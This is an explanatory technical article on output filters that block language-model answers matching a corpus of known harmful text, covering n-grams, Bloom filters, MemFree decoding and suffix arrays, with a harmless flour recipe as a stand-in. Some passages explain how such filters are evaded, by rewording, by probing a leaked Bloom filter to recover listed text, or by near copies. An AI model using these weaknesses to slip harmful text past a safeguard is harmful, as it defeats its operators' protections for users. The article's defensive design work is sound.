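# Filtering AI outputs by matching them against known harmful text

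## Checking a model's output against a list of known harmful text

Output matching is a safeguard for language models, the programs that write text in response to users' requests. The model's operator gathers documents known to be dangerous, such as weapon-making instructions or extremist manuals, into a searchable collection called the blocklist corpus. Software compares each answer with the corpus before the user sees it, much as a plagiarism checker would, and withholds any answer that overlaps too much with a listed document.

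The method suits models that a company runs on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run it without the filter, as Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) point out in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*.

In the examples, this harmless sentence stands in for a passage from the blocklist corpus: "Mix the flour with warm water and let it stand overnight."

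### How a model comes to repeat a passage

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "Mix the flour with warm", for example, it might give "water" a probability of 60% and "milk" 20%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so modest differences per token become large over a sentence. If each of the stand-in's eleven words counts as one token and the model gives every correct word a 30% chance, the full sentence turns up about twice in a million tries. At 90% per word, it turns up nearly one time in three.

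*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization as a model assigning unusually high probability to a particular training sequence, which indicates that its weights encode something about that sequence. The model may still never output the memorized text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) therefore treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction, the reproduction of the text, as a fact about its outputs, which are all that an output filter deals with.

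Harmful passages get into a model's weights because developers train models on huge collections of web pages, some of which are harmful. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 4.1% of pages are toxic in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The figures are 3.9% for FineWeb and 2.11% for C4, two cleaned collections derived from Common Crawl. The paper counts pages as toxic if they promote or enable harm, and puts news reports and health advice on the same subjects in a separate class.

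In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked 200,000 outputs from three open models for word-for-word copies, at least 50 tokens long, of text in the models' own training corpora. Such copies appeared in 0.4–2.8% of outputs when the prompt was an ordinary sentence and in 9.0–13.6% when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the figure ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the corpus, but most of those copies were licences, program code and page templates.

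These are copies of any training text, harmful or not, and the harmful share is probably tiny. Repetition in training matters a great deal. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models and privacy, argues that the risk from exact reproduction is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times in training. Barmina and colleagues give some reason for caution about that claim. They found that 6.6% of one model's unprompted outputs contained long stretches that occur exactly once in its training corpus, though slightly altered copies may exist elsewhere in the corpus. They tested only base models, which have had no further training as chat assistants, and they warn against applying the rates to other models. Still, a manual mirrored on dozens of websites looks much more likely to be recalled word for word than an obscure page that a crawler collected once.

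A model can output a listed passage without having memorized it, by copying text that the user pasted into the prompt or that a search tool fetched. Researchers who study memorization have to exclude such copying because it isn't evidence of what the weights contain. The distinction hardly matters for the filter, since a listed passage in the output is a match wherever the model got it.

### The filter, step by step

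First, someone has to collect the harmful documents. Software then normalizes them by removing differences that shouldn't count. Suppose a document on the list contains "mix the flour with warm water and let it stand overnight", and the model writes "First MIX the flour with warm water, and let it stand overnight!" In a character-by-character comparison, the capitals in "MIX" and the comma interrupt the match, so the longest shared run is five words. Lower-casing both texts and stripping the punctuation restores all eleven. The software has to normalize the documents and the model's output in the same way, or it will miss true copies.

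The search pipeline that Altemir Marinas and colleagues built for web text normalizes more heavily. It removes page formatting, turns accented letters into plain ones, drops very common words such as "the" and "and", and reduces words to their stems, so that "running" becomes "run". For exact searches, they keep a second version of the text without the last three changes. Heavier normalization finds more disguised copies but also produces more coincidental matches.

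The next component is the index, a data structure built in advance so that a large corpus can be searched quickly. One common kind records every document and position where each word occurs. To find "warm water" without rereading the documents, the software fetches the positions of "warm" and "water" and checks where "water" directly follows "warm".

Once the index is built, the software can compare each new output with the corpus. For each token in an output, Barmina and colleagues looked up the longest stretch starting at that token that also occurs in the corpus. Their index held ordinary training data, but the procedure would be the same for harmful text. If a model writes "mix the flour with warm water until smooth", the longest stretch it shares with the stand-in passage is six words.

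That number is a simple score. A filter could instead count the edits that separate the output from a listed passage, or measure how close the two are in meaning. With any score, the operator sets a threshold at which the filter acts. The filter would flag the sentence about smooth dough at a threshold of five words but not at eight.

A low threshold for match length flags many coincidental matches. Cooper gives the example of "two cups on the table", a five-word run that a writer might produce without having seen any particular book. Studies of memorization usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper and colleagues measured coincidental matches on Wikipedia text with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Given the preceding text, the model reproduced 7.54% of ten-token endings from articles it had trained on. It reproduced endings from articles it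 had never seen about 24% as often, because they were predictable. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% for articles it had trained on and 0.02% for unseen articles.

Unlike these studies, a safety filter doesn't need to prove where a passage came from, but it has the same problem with predictable phrases. A threshold of 50 tokens would never flag the flour sentence on its own, so either the real list entries must be longer than this stand-in or the threshold must be lower.

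Last, when the system finds a match, it can withhold the answer, replace part of it or have the model try again. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a similar layer between model and user. This layer blocks, corrects or redirects outputs, but dictionaries and trained classifiers trigger it rather than a corpus of documents. A filter may wait for the complete answer, or check after every token and steer the model away before it finishes copying a known text.

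### Counting the mistakes

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless output that the filter flags. A false negative is a harmful output that it lets through. Suppose an operator tests a filter on 10,000 outputs and human reviewers judge 100 of them harmful. These counts are invented:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 60 | 40 (false negatives) |
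| Harmless output | 30 (false positives) | 9,870 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, which here is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the filter flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision.

Precision also depends on how rare harmful output is. If the same filter runs on a service where one output in 10,000 is harmful, a million outputs contain 100 harmful ones, and the filter still catches 60. But it also flags harmless text at the same rate as before, 30 in 9,900, which produces about 3,030 false positives and lowers precision to 2%. A precision figure therefore means little unless readers also know what share of the texts was harmful.

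### Safeguards that resemble it

Banning a list of words is the simplest and crudest method related to output matching. To block the stand-in passage, the list would have to include "flour" or "overnight", which would also block most text about baking. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, searched 8.6 trillion tokens of training data for words from published lists of offensive and dangerous terms. The most frequent matches were general words that people need to discuss important subjects, including "dying" and "killing" in several languages. Mendu and colleagues similarly object that a keyword filter can flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the term "self-harm". Output matching looks for the words of a particular passage in order, so an article can use every word on the list and still not match.

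Developers can also act earlier, by removing harmful documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone build a biological weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 papers in a public collection of sensitive papers. The model then checked that each term was relevant by itself. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers were in the sensitive papers, which left 6,178 terms.

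The filter flagged a document if it contained at least two of these terms. Under this rule, 91.58% of the documents for the main stage of training passed without further review. The rest could go to a second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored each document in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above a cut-off. The strictest version of the pipeline skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term list had flagged.

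The term list alone had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% once the researchers added web documents. Precision fell partly because the list had already flagged the web documents they added. These results are typical of a fast first stage, which misses almost no harmful text but also flags a lot of harmless text. A slower second stage then separates the two.

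*Deep Ignorance* filters training data, not model outputs. Its strictest filtering cut accuracy from 36% to 24%, roughly what guessing would give, on a test of sensitive biology in which the model rates each possible answer separately. The average score on general tests fell by half a percentage point. But the filtered models could answer questions using the abstract of a relevant paper when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an output filter would still have been useful there.

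A trained classifier can also check a model's output, using patterns learned from labelled examples to classify an answer as harmful or safe. It can flag text nobody has written before, but its decisions, unlike a matching filter's, can't be traced to a source document. Some systems combine the two methods. *Class-RAG* (2024), an earlier system for screening prompts, retrieves the nearest entries from two libraries of labelled examples, one safe and one unsafe, and passes them to a classifier that makes the decision.

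### Where a blocklist corpus can come from

Experts have already assembled some suitable collections. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used come from a set of 24,453 that biosecurity researchers compiled for testing models, and anyone who wants the set has to register. Technology companies share lists of fingerprints of known extremist material. An operator could also search the training data itself, on the reasoning that a model is most likely to repeat text it was trained on.

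A large blocklist is hard to check by hand. Mendu and colleagues ran a deliberately broad automatic screen over a million random web pages, which flagged about 50,000 as possibly harmful. Two experts then labelled 491 of those pages by hand. No one will check the other 49,500 as carefully, so a large blocklist corpus will depend on automatic judgments and contain their errors.

A list built from the documents a training-data filter rejects would be easy to assemble but could include a lot of harmless text. The strict version of the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents from the main stage of training, or about 34.5 million. Its precision was around one half on the test sets and is very likely lower on the open web, so a large part of the removed text would be ordinary biology. An output filter built on it would block students copying out a textbook definition.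 Adding the classifier with a high cut-off reduced the share removed to 0.94%, or a little under four million documents, but missed more harmful text.

Even a harmful document consists mostly of harmless sentences. Scientific papers, for example, carry licence notices, and Barmina and colleagues saw models produce an open-access licence notice after a prompt taken from academic writing. If the operator indexes whole papers, the filter will count this harmless notice as a match of well over 50 tokens. To avoid this, the operator can index only the dangerous passages, which takes expert labour, or remove every stretch that also occurs in a benign reference corpus, a collection of ordinary text kept for measuring how often harmless writing matches.

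The finished corpus is also a library of dangerous text in its own right, and the operator has to guard it.

### How much direct evidence there is

There is little direct evidence on output filters that search a large indexed corpus of harmful text. The closest work is *TRACEALIGN* (2025), which traces a model's unsafe answers back to training documents using both wording and meaning. In one example, a model gives a dangerous answer to an innocuous-looking prompt, and *TRACEALIGN* links the answer to training text that is similar in both respects. This supports the premise behind these filters, that some harmful output has a findable source. However, tracing an answer already known to be unsafe is easier than picking out the unsafe answers from everything a model writes.

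Other projects have built an index without testing it as an output filter. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe their index of the training data for Apertus, a Swiss language model, as a safety tool, but they used it to count harmful terms in that data and compared no outputs with it. Earlier work on an index of FineWeb text came closer to testing a filter. To see whether exact lookup could detect a model repeating its training data, Altemir Marinas and colleagues took passages of up to 300 words from a small Swiss German web corpus and searched for each one. The median search took about 7 milliseconds for ten words and 105 milliseconds for 300, and at least 98.7% of searches at every length found a match. These speeds are encouraging, but the high match rate was almost guaranteed because the passages came from the corpus itself.

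Most of the measured evidence comes from filters for copyrighted text and public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, describe the filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. When an optional setting was on, Copilot withheld suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code. GitHub had not published the exact procedure, so the researchers built their own filter, which checked output against an 800-gigabyte collection of general text. Indexes have since grown much larger, and the largest one that Barmina and colleagues searched in 2026 covers 52 terabytes.

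Findings about how copyright filters run should carry over fairly well to harmful text, because the speed of an index and the frequency of a common phrase don't depend on whether the text is dangerous. Findings about how much the filters catch may not. Copyright mainly protects wording, so a filter for copied wording suits it, but instructions are dangerous because of what they tell the reader to do. "Combine flour and lukewarm water in the evening and leave them till morning" shares no two consecutive words with the stand-in passage, yet it makes the same dough. Letting it through would be correct for a copyright filter but a false negative for a safety filter.

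## Exact matching with n-grams and Bloom filters

A simple way to detect a copied passage is to split the blocklist corpus into short, overlapping n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens), store them, and check whether any n-gram in the model's output is among them. This method finds only verbatim matches, so it would miss the reworded flour recipe, but it takes little enough compute to run on every token a model writes.

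### Cutting a passage into n-grams

The stand-in passage has eleven words. Its first 5-gram is "mix the flour with warm", its second is "the flour with warm water", and its last is "and let it stand overnight". A text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, so the passage has seven 5-grams.

If the model writes "hot" instead of "warm", the five 5-grams that contained "warm" no longer match, leaving only "water and let it stand" and "and let it stand overnight". A filter that acts on a single shared 5-gram would still catch the sentence, but one that requires three would not. Longer n-grams are more fragile. When n is 7 or more, every n-gram in the sentence contains "warm", so this one change leaves no matches.

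N-grams can also be made of characters. In lower case and without its full stop, the passage is 56 characters long, so it has seven 50-character n-grams. Character n-grams don't depend on how the software splits text into words, which helps with program code and languages written without spaces.

Token n-grams suit a filter that runs while the model is writing, since the output already arrives in tokens, but tokens vary a lot in length. Ippolito and colleagues note that the word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" alone takes up ten or more tokens. They used a vocabulary built for English, which can split a common word in another language into several tokens. Ten tokens of German therefore cover less text than ten tokens of English and are more likely to match by coincidence. A sentence in capitals also splits into many more tokens than the same sentence in lower case, so a filter that compares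 raw tokens will probably find no overlap between the two.

### What normalization changes

*MixtureVitae* (2025) normalized the text of its training dataset before using n-gram matching to check whether the dataset contained questions from the tests that the researchers planned to give their models. The software first converts variant forms of a character to a standard one. For example, it separates the first two letters of "flour", which may be fused into a single symbol in text copied from a PDF. It then lower-cases the text, splits it into tokens, removes common English words and cuts the rest into 13-grams.

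Removing common words makes some edits easier to catch and others harder. Without "the", "with", "and" and "it", the stand-in passage becomes "mix flour warm water let stand overnight", which has three 5-grams. An output that reads "Mix flour with the warm water, and let stand overnight" matches all three. But all three also contain "warm", so changing it to "hot" leaves no matches. In the full text, two 5-grams still match after that change.

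The same pipeline discards standard exam instructions and every 13-gram that also occurs in the tests' published training questions, so the remaining 13-grams are specific to the test questions. Removing text found in a benign reference corpus from a blocklist similarly leaves only its distinctive passages.

Differences in spacing can make an exact filter miss copied text. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, show a news article with a space before every comma. The model copied the article without those spaces, and an exact filter missed much of the copying. The output also contained "15inches" and "huricanes". Deleting all spaces and punctuation before cutting the text into character n-grams would remove the mismatches caused by the commas and "15inches", but not the one caused by "huricanes".

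Operators also need to test that their normalization works. According to GitHub's documentation, the Copilot filter ignored spaces and tabs, yet Ippolito and colleagues saw copied code pass the filter with only its spacing changed. They suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

### Short n-grams and long n-grams

A small n, like a low threshold, flags ordinary phrases such as "let it stand". In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) measured how quickly this problem shrinks as n grows. In a large sample of the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text for training language models, 79% of 10-character n-grams also occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 7.5% of 25-character n-grams and 1.6% of 50-character n-grams.

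They settled on 50 characters, or roughly eight words. Unrelated texts can still share a string of that length. For example, one 50-character n-gram occurred both in the Pile and in news articles published three years after the Pile's release, and nearly all of it was the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" followed by a comma. Names of institutions, laws and chemicals will cause the same problem in a safety filter, since harmless documents use them too.

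A large n makes the filter miss any copy shorter than n words, as well as longer copies with regular small changes. If an output copies a listed manual but changes every tenth word, the longest unbroken run is nine words, so no 10-gram matches even though nine tenths of the wording is the same.

### How a Bloom filter stores the n-grams

Storing the n-grams as plain text takes a lot of space because overlapping n-grams repeat the same words. A hundred million n-grams of 50 characters each would fill 5 gigabytes. A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom devised in 1970, needs much less space because it doesn't store the text.

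A Bloom filter consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Here, each number is a position in the row of bits.

To insert an n-gram, the software runs it through every hash function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it calculates the positions the same way and reads the bits there. The table shows a filter with 16 bits and three hash functions, using invented positions.

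| Step | 5-gram | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | mix the flour with warm | 2, 7, 11 | Bits 2, 7 and 11 become 1 |
| Insert | the flour with warm water | 4, 7, 14 | Bits 4 and 14 become 1; bit 7 already is |
| Look up | the flour with warm water | 4, 7, 14 | All are 1: possibly in the set |
| Look up | the flour with hot water | 4, 9, 11 | Bit 9 is 0: certainly not in the set |
| Look up | sing the song once more | 2, 4, 14 | All are 1: possibly in the set |

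The last result is wrong. Nobody inserted "sing the song once more", but the two insertions happened to set all three of its bits.

A Bloom filter has no false negatives. Inserting an n-gram only changes bits from 0 to 1, and nothing changes them back, so a lookup for a listed n-gram always finds its bits set. This guarantee covers only lookups. If a model changes a word in a dangerous passage, the new n-grams were never in the set, so the lookup correctly finds no match and the harmful output can get through.

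The operator can't delete an entry from a Bloom filter, because clearing bit 7 to remove one 5-gram would also remove the other one that uses it. If a reviewer finds a harmless document on the list, someone has to rebuild the filter without it. A hit also doesn't show which document matched, so investigating it takes a second search in a full index.

*StarCoder* (2023), which introduced an open model for writing code, describes a code editor plug-in that checks the model's suggestions against a Bloom filter of 50-character strings from its training code. Users can then look up a match in a searchable index of the same code. The filter takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the training data. It includes common and generic snippets, so some matches will be routine code that many programmers have written independently.

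### How large the filter has to be

The Bloom filter's size depends on how many n-grams the operator inserts and how many false positives are acceptable. Let N be the number of n-grams, m the number of bits in the filter, k the number of hash functions, and p the probability that a lookup wrongly returns "possibly in the set" for an unlisted n-gram.

Each insertion sets k positions, more or less at random. After N insertions, the chance that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kN/m). A wrong hit requires k bits that are all 1, so

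p ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With few hash functions, each lookup checks too few bits. With many, the insertions fill the row with 1s. The best compromise leaves half the bits at 0, which happens when

k = (m/N) ln 2

Each of the k bits is then 1 with a probability of one half, so p = (1/2)^k. Solving for m gives the size of the filter:

m = −N ln(p) / (ln 2)²

For an error rate of 1%, −ln(0.01) is 4.605 and (ln 2)² is 0.480, so the filter needs about 9.6 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten takes another 4.8 bits per n-gram. An error rate of one in a billion takes 43.1 bits per n-gram and 30 hash functions. At that rate, a filter for a hundred million n-grams needs 4.31 billion bits, or about 0.54 gigabytes. The length of the n-grams isn't in the formula, so 50-word n-grams take no more space than 5-word ones.

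A blocklist of a thousand books, each 100,000 words long, contains about a hundred million overlapping word n-grams. A Bloom filter storing them would fit easily in an ordinary laptop's memory, even at a very low false-positive rate.

Measured sizes agree with the formula. Marone and Van Durme built a filter for the Pile that took 27 gigabytes at an intended error rate of one in 1,000. They put the size at 18 gigabytes for one in 100 and 36 gigabytes for one in 10,000, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds 9 gigabytes. They also tested the 27-gigabyte filter on news articles written after the Pile's release and checked each hit against a full-text index. The measured error rate was 7 in 10,000, slightly lower than intended.

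Memory becomes a constraint when the corpus is a whole training set. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building training data, used a Bloom filter of 13-grams to remove repeated text. For a trillion tokens, a false match rate of one in a trillion would have required 6.5 terabytes of memory. The researchers accepted a rate of 1% instead, because their software deleted a document only if a large share of its n-grams had occurred before. Suppose a document has 100 n-grams, 60 of them are repeats, and the software deletes documents with at least 80 matches. The document would be deleted by mistake only if at least 20 of the other 40 lookups returned false matches. On average fewer than one would, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in 100 million.

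The same reasoning applies to an output filter that acts only when many n-grams match. A filter that acts on a single match needs a much lower error rate, because checking a long response takes hundreds of lookups and each one can return a false match.

The operator also has to estimate N correctly. *FLUX* (2026), another project that removes repeated text from training data, compared error rates from one in ten trillion to one in ten. Relaxing the rate to one in a million or one in a thousand made the run faster without changing how much text the software kept. But when a filter had too few bits for each n-gram, its real error rate exceeded the nominal one, and the software began to delete text that wasn't repeated. A blocklist that grows over time could easily run short of bits in the same way. If an operator sizes a filter for 100 million n-grams at a 1% error rate and inserts 200 million,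 the formula for p gives a rate of about 16%.

### Storing only some of the n-grams

Marone and Van Durme saved space by inserting only n-grams that don't overlap. With 5-grams, the stand-in passage would have only two entries, "mix the flour with warm" and "water and let it stand", with "overnight" left over. The software still checks every overlapping 5-gram of the output, so it finds these entries wherever they occur.

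With this saving, the filter can miss longer copies. An output containing "flour with warm water and let it" copies seven words of the passage but includes neither entry in full. A copy is guaranteed to include a full entry only if it is at least 2n − 1 units long, which is nine words here and 99 characters for 50-character n-grams.

Spacing the entries evenly also helps to weed out false positives. When an output matches at one position and again exactly n units later, the software joins the matches into a chain. Several false positives in a row at that spacing are very unlikely. Marone and Van Durme found only isolated matches in the new news articles, and no chains.

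A Bloom filter contains no readable text, which is an advantage when the list holds dangerous material, but someone who obtained a copy could still recover some of the text. If the filter holds every overlapping n-gram, an attacker who knows the start of a passage can try each possible next token, keep the one that gives a hit, and continue from there. A very low false-positive rate makes this easier because fewer wrong guesses give a hit. If the filter holds only non-overlapping n-grams, the attacker has to guess n tokens at once, which is far harder. An operator that stores overlapping n-grams should therefore guard the filter almost as carefully as the documents.

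### MemFree decoding

MemFree decoding, which Ippolito and colleagues built in 2022 to study safeguards like Copilot's, is the best-known use of a Bloom filter on a model's output. They indexed ordinary training text rather than harmful documents.

The obvious approach is to let the model finish, check the result and start again if it contains a copy. This fails when the model is very confident in a memorized passage, since it will write the same thing every time. MemFree checks each token before the model commits to it:

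1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The software takes the most likely token and joins it to the n − 1 tokens before it, which makes one n-gram.
3. It looks up this n-gram in the Bloom filter.
4. If the lookup gives a hit, the software sets the token's probability to zero and tries the next most likely token.
5. If there is no hit, the token becomes part of the output, and the process starts again.

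One lookup per candidate is enough because the software has already checked the n-grams that end earlier in the output.

Suppose the filter holds the 5-grams of the stand-in passage, each word is one token, and the user's prompt ends with "Mix the flour with warm". As before, the model gives "water" a probability of 60% and "milk" 20%. The software suppresses "water" because "the flour with warm water" is on the list, so the model writes "milk". The next four 5-grams all contain "milk" and none is on the list, so the model can continue with "and let it stand". The software then suppresses "overnight" because it would complete "and let it stand overnight", which is also on the list. The result might be "Mix the flour with warm milk and let it stand until morning". None of the 5-grams that the model completed is on the list, but the recipe is still recognizably the same.

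Ippolito and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models on the Pile, so the researchers could index the training data itself. They added every 10-gram of tokens that occurred at least 10 times to the Bloom filter. Models are most likely to memorize repeated text, and leaving out the rest shrank the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. The smaller filter used seven hash functions and had an error rate of 1%.

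The test passages also came from the Pile. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and let it write the next 50, always taking the most likely token available. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without MemFree and 4 with it.

The lookups worked correctly, but those 4 passages occurred fewer than 10 times in the Pile, so their 10-grams weren't in the filter. Such a cut-off is a sensible way to limit the filter's size for a training set of 800 gigabytes. A blocklist corpus is much smaller, and a dangerous document may exist in only one copy, so an operator should insert all the n-grams specific to that document.

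The fall from 12,000 to 4 is not very surprising, because a 50-token continuation contains 41 complete 10-grams and a match on any one of them prevents an exact copy. The experiment shows that the software works and that the remaining copies came from rare passages. It doesn't measure how much recognizable copying is left, and Ippolito and colleagues stress that many outputs stayed close to the original.

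One processor core carried out 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds, or about 5 microseconds each. An average output of 50 tokens needed 42 lookups, which comes to a fifth of a millisecond. Lookups should be just as fast with a list of harmful text. Most outputs needed fewer than five tokens changed. The main drawback was that, at n = 10, the filter also blocked some correct answers to benchmark questions.

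### Later tests of MemFree

Wei and colleagues tested MemFree in 2024 as a way to honour copyright requests. They put 1,000 news articles on a blocklist, then prompted Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023, with an article and some opening words to continue. They compared the outputs with the article on eight measures of similarity, from exact wording to meaning. The win rate in the table is the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on one measure for one article. The second column gives the model's score, out of 100, on factual questions about the blocklisted articles.

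| n | Win rate at reducing similarity | Score on questions about listed articles | Speed relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24.2% | 53.9 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 63.0% | 47.3 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 48.4% | 53.5 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 43.0% | 53.9 | 0.95 |

Matching on the shortest n-grams reduced copying the most but also blocked some correct answers. In one output, MemFree changed the "2008" hurricane season to "200". Wei and colleagues count lost facts as damage because copyright doesn't protect facts. An operator filtering against a list of dangerous instructions might want to lose some facts, but a wrong number in an otherwise harmless answer would still be a fault.

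MemFree helped much less when the model was trained on the articles instead of being given them in the prompt. At n = 6, its win rate was 24.8%, compared with 19.6% with no filter. This is discouraging for a safety filter, which has to handle memorized text as well as text from the prompt.

The slowdown of 5–8% is larger than expected from the lookup times, perhaps because of how the researchers built the software. The slowdown was only 1% with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which takes longer to compute each token.

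*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) tested MemFree on larger and newer open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. It prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and tried values of n from 3 to 10. To score each method, it compared the model's copying with that of a smaller model trained only on openly licensed text, whose output can match a novel only by coincidence. A score of 100% means the method removed all copying beyond that baseline.

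The researchers paired each of the three large models with two of these smaller ones. MemFree reached a score of 75% in only one of the six pairings, and quality suffered. In that pairing, web sources supported 37% of the factual claims in the model's biographies, and its prose scored 3.18 out of 5 for fluency. The method that He and colleagues propose, which keeps the large model's word choices close to those of the small one, reached 53% for supported claims and 4.02 for fluency.

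These scores look far worse than a fall from 12,000 to 4, partly because four of the six measures of copying in *Anchored Decoding* count near matches, which MemFree isn't designed to stop. The blocklist was also different. For each prompt, the software retrieved the single closest passage from a collection of books and blocked only the n-grams in that passage. If it retrieved the wrong passage, MemFree had nothing useful to block. A Bloom filter of the whole collection would avoid this retrieval problem but wouldn't help with near matches.

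A match can also trigger responses other than suppressing a single token. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes MemFree as "hard removal" of listed n-grams and proposes BloomScrub, which rewrites the copied passage instead. Swapping one token seems particularly risky for dangerous instructions, since the model may still give the rest of the recipe. An operator could use the same Bloom filter to stop the answer at the first reliable match.

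## Suffix arrays and other searchable indexes

Software has to search the text itself to find out which document a Bloom filter hit came from and how far the copying continues. A suffix array makes this search fast, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

### Building a suffix array by hand

Suppose the whole corpus is "Mix warm water with flour, then add warm water". Normalization removes the comma and puts all nine words in lower case. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has nine suffixes. Suffix 1 is the whole sentence, suffix 2 starts at the first "warm", and suffix 9 is just "water".

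The software sorts the suffixes alphabetically, word by word. If one suffix is the beginning of another, the shorter one goes first.

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | add warm water |
| 2 | 5 | flour then add warm water |
| 3 | 1 | mix warm water with flour then add warm water |
| 4 | 6 | then add warm water |
| 5 | 8 | warm water |
| 6 | 2 | warm water with flour then add warm water |
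| 7 | 9 | water |
| 8 | 3 | water with flour then add warm water |
| 9 | 4 | with flour then add warm water |

The suffix array is just the middle column: 7, 5, 1, 6, 8, 2, 9, 3, 4. The software keeps one copy of the corpus and reads words from it as needed.

To find "water with", the software runs a binary search, which halves the remaining rows at each step. It starts at the middle row, row 5. "Warm water" comes before "water with" alphabetically, so the match must be in rows 6 to 9. Next it tries row 7, where "water" on its own also comes before "water with", which leaves rows 8 and 9. Row 8 begins with "water with", and the array gives its position as word 3.

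All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the array, just as all words beginning with "over" are together in a dictionary. Any suffix that sorts between two suffixes beginning with "warm water" must also begin with "warm water". Here, the two occurrences are in rows 5 and 6. To count a phrase's occurrences, the software needs only the first and last of its rows, even if there are millions.

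### What a search costs

Each comparison halves the remaining rows, so searching a corpus of N tokens takes about log₂ N steps, which is at most 4 for the toy corpus and about 40 for a trillion tokens. In the standard analysis, the time to count the occurrences of a phrase of L tokens grows in proportion to L + log N.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine of the same name that uses suffix arrays to search the training data of language models. Its binary search can reread the phrase at every step, so in theory the search time grows with the length of the phrase times the logarithm of the corpus size. In practice the length of the phrase hardly matters, because fetching data from disk takes far longer than comparing it. On the Pile, counting a phrase took 13 milliseconds for 2 tokens and 14 milliseconds for 1,000. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it took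 about 20 milliseconds.

Infini-gram uses 7 bytes of storage per token. Two bytes hold the token's ID, which is enough because the vocabulary has fewer than 65,536 entries, and five hold its entry in the suffix array. For the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, the index takes up about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one large machine. A table of every 5-gram and its count would have taken up 28 terabytes and answered queries about 5-grams only.

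A blocklist corpus would need far less space. The thousand books from the Bloom filter example contain roughly 135 million tokens, so their suffix array would take just under a gigabyte. That is more than the 0.54 gigabytes of a very accurate Bloom filter, but it still fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

Reading an index from disk is about a thousand times slower than reading it from memory. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reduced the disk reads for an exact search to one. The method keeps a thinned-out copy of the sorted list in memory, uses it to find the right block of the full list, and reads only that block from disk. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of exact searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 for infini-gram. The index took 21.6 terabytes, including the text, and infini-gram's took 9.9. An operator with a small blocklist doesn't need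 this method, but it could help with a large benign reference corpus.

### Finding the longest match with one lookup

Any part of a model's output might be copied, so a filter usually has no specific phrase to search for. The most useful result is the longest match starting at each position in the output. The obvious way to find it is to search for the first word from that position, then the first two, then the first three, until nothing matches. For a long copied passage, this takes hundreds of searches per position.

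Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe OLMoTrace as the first system to trace a model's outputs to its full training data in real time. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data. OLMoTrace finds the longest match starting at each position in an output with a single search of a suffix array. It searches for all the text from that position to the end of the output. That text almost never occurs in the corpus, but the binary search still ends at the place where it would belong in the sorted list. The longest match is always with one of the two entries next to that place.

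Suppose the longest match from some position in the output is three words. Because the suffixes are sorted, all those beginning with these three words form one block. The output from that position on begins with the same words, so its place is inside the block or at its edge, and at least one of its neighbours also begins with them.

For example, if the model writes "mix warm water then add flour", the toy corpus gives these results:

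| Text from this position | Neighbouring rows | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| mix warm water then add flour | 2 and 3 | mix warm water |
| warm water then add flour | 5 and 6 | warm water |
| water then add flour | 7 and 8 | water |
| then add flour | 3 and 4 | then add |
| add flour | 1 only | add |
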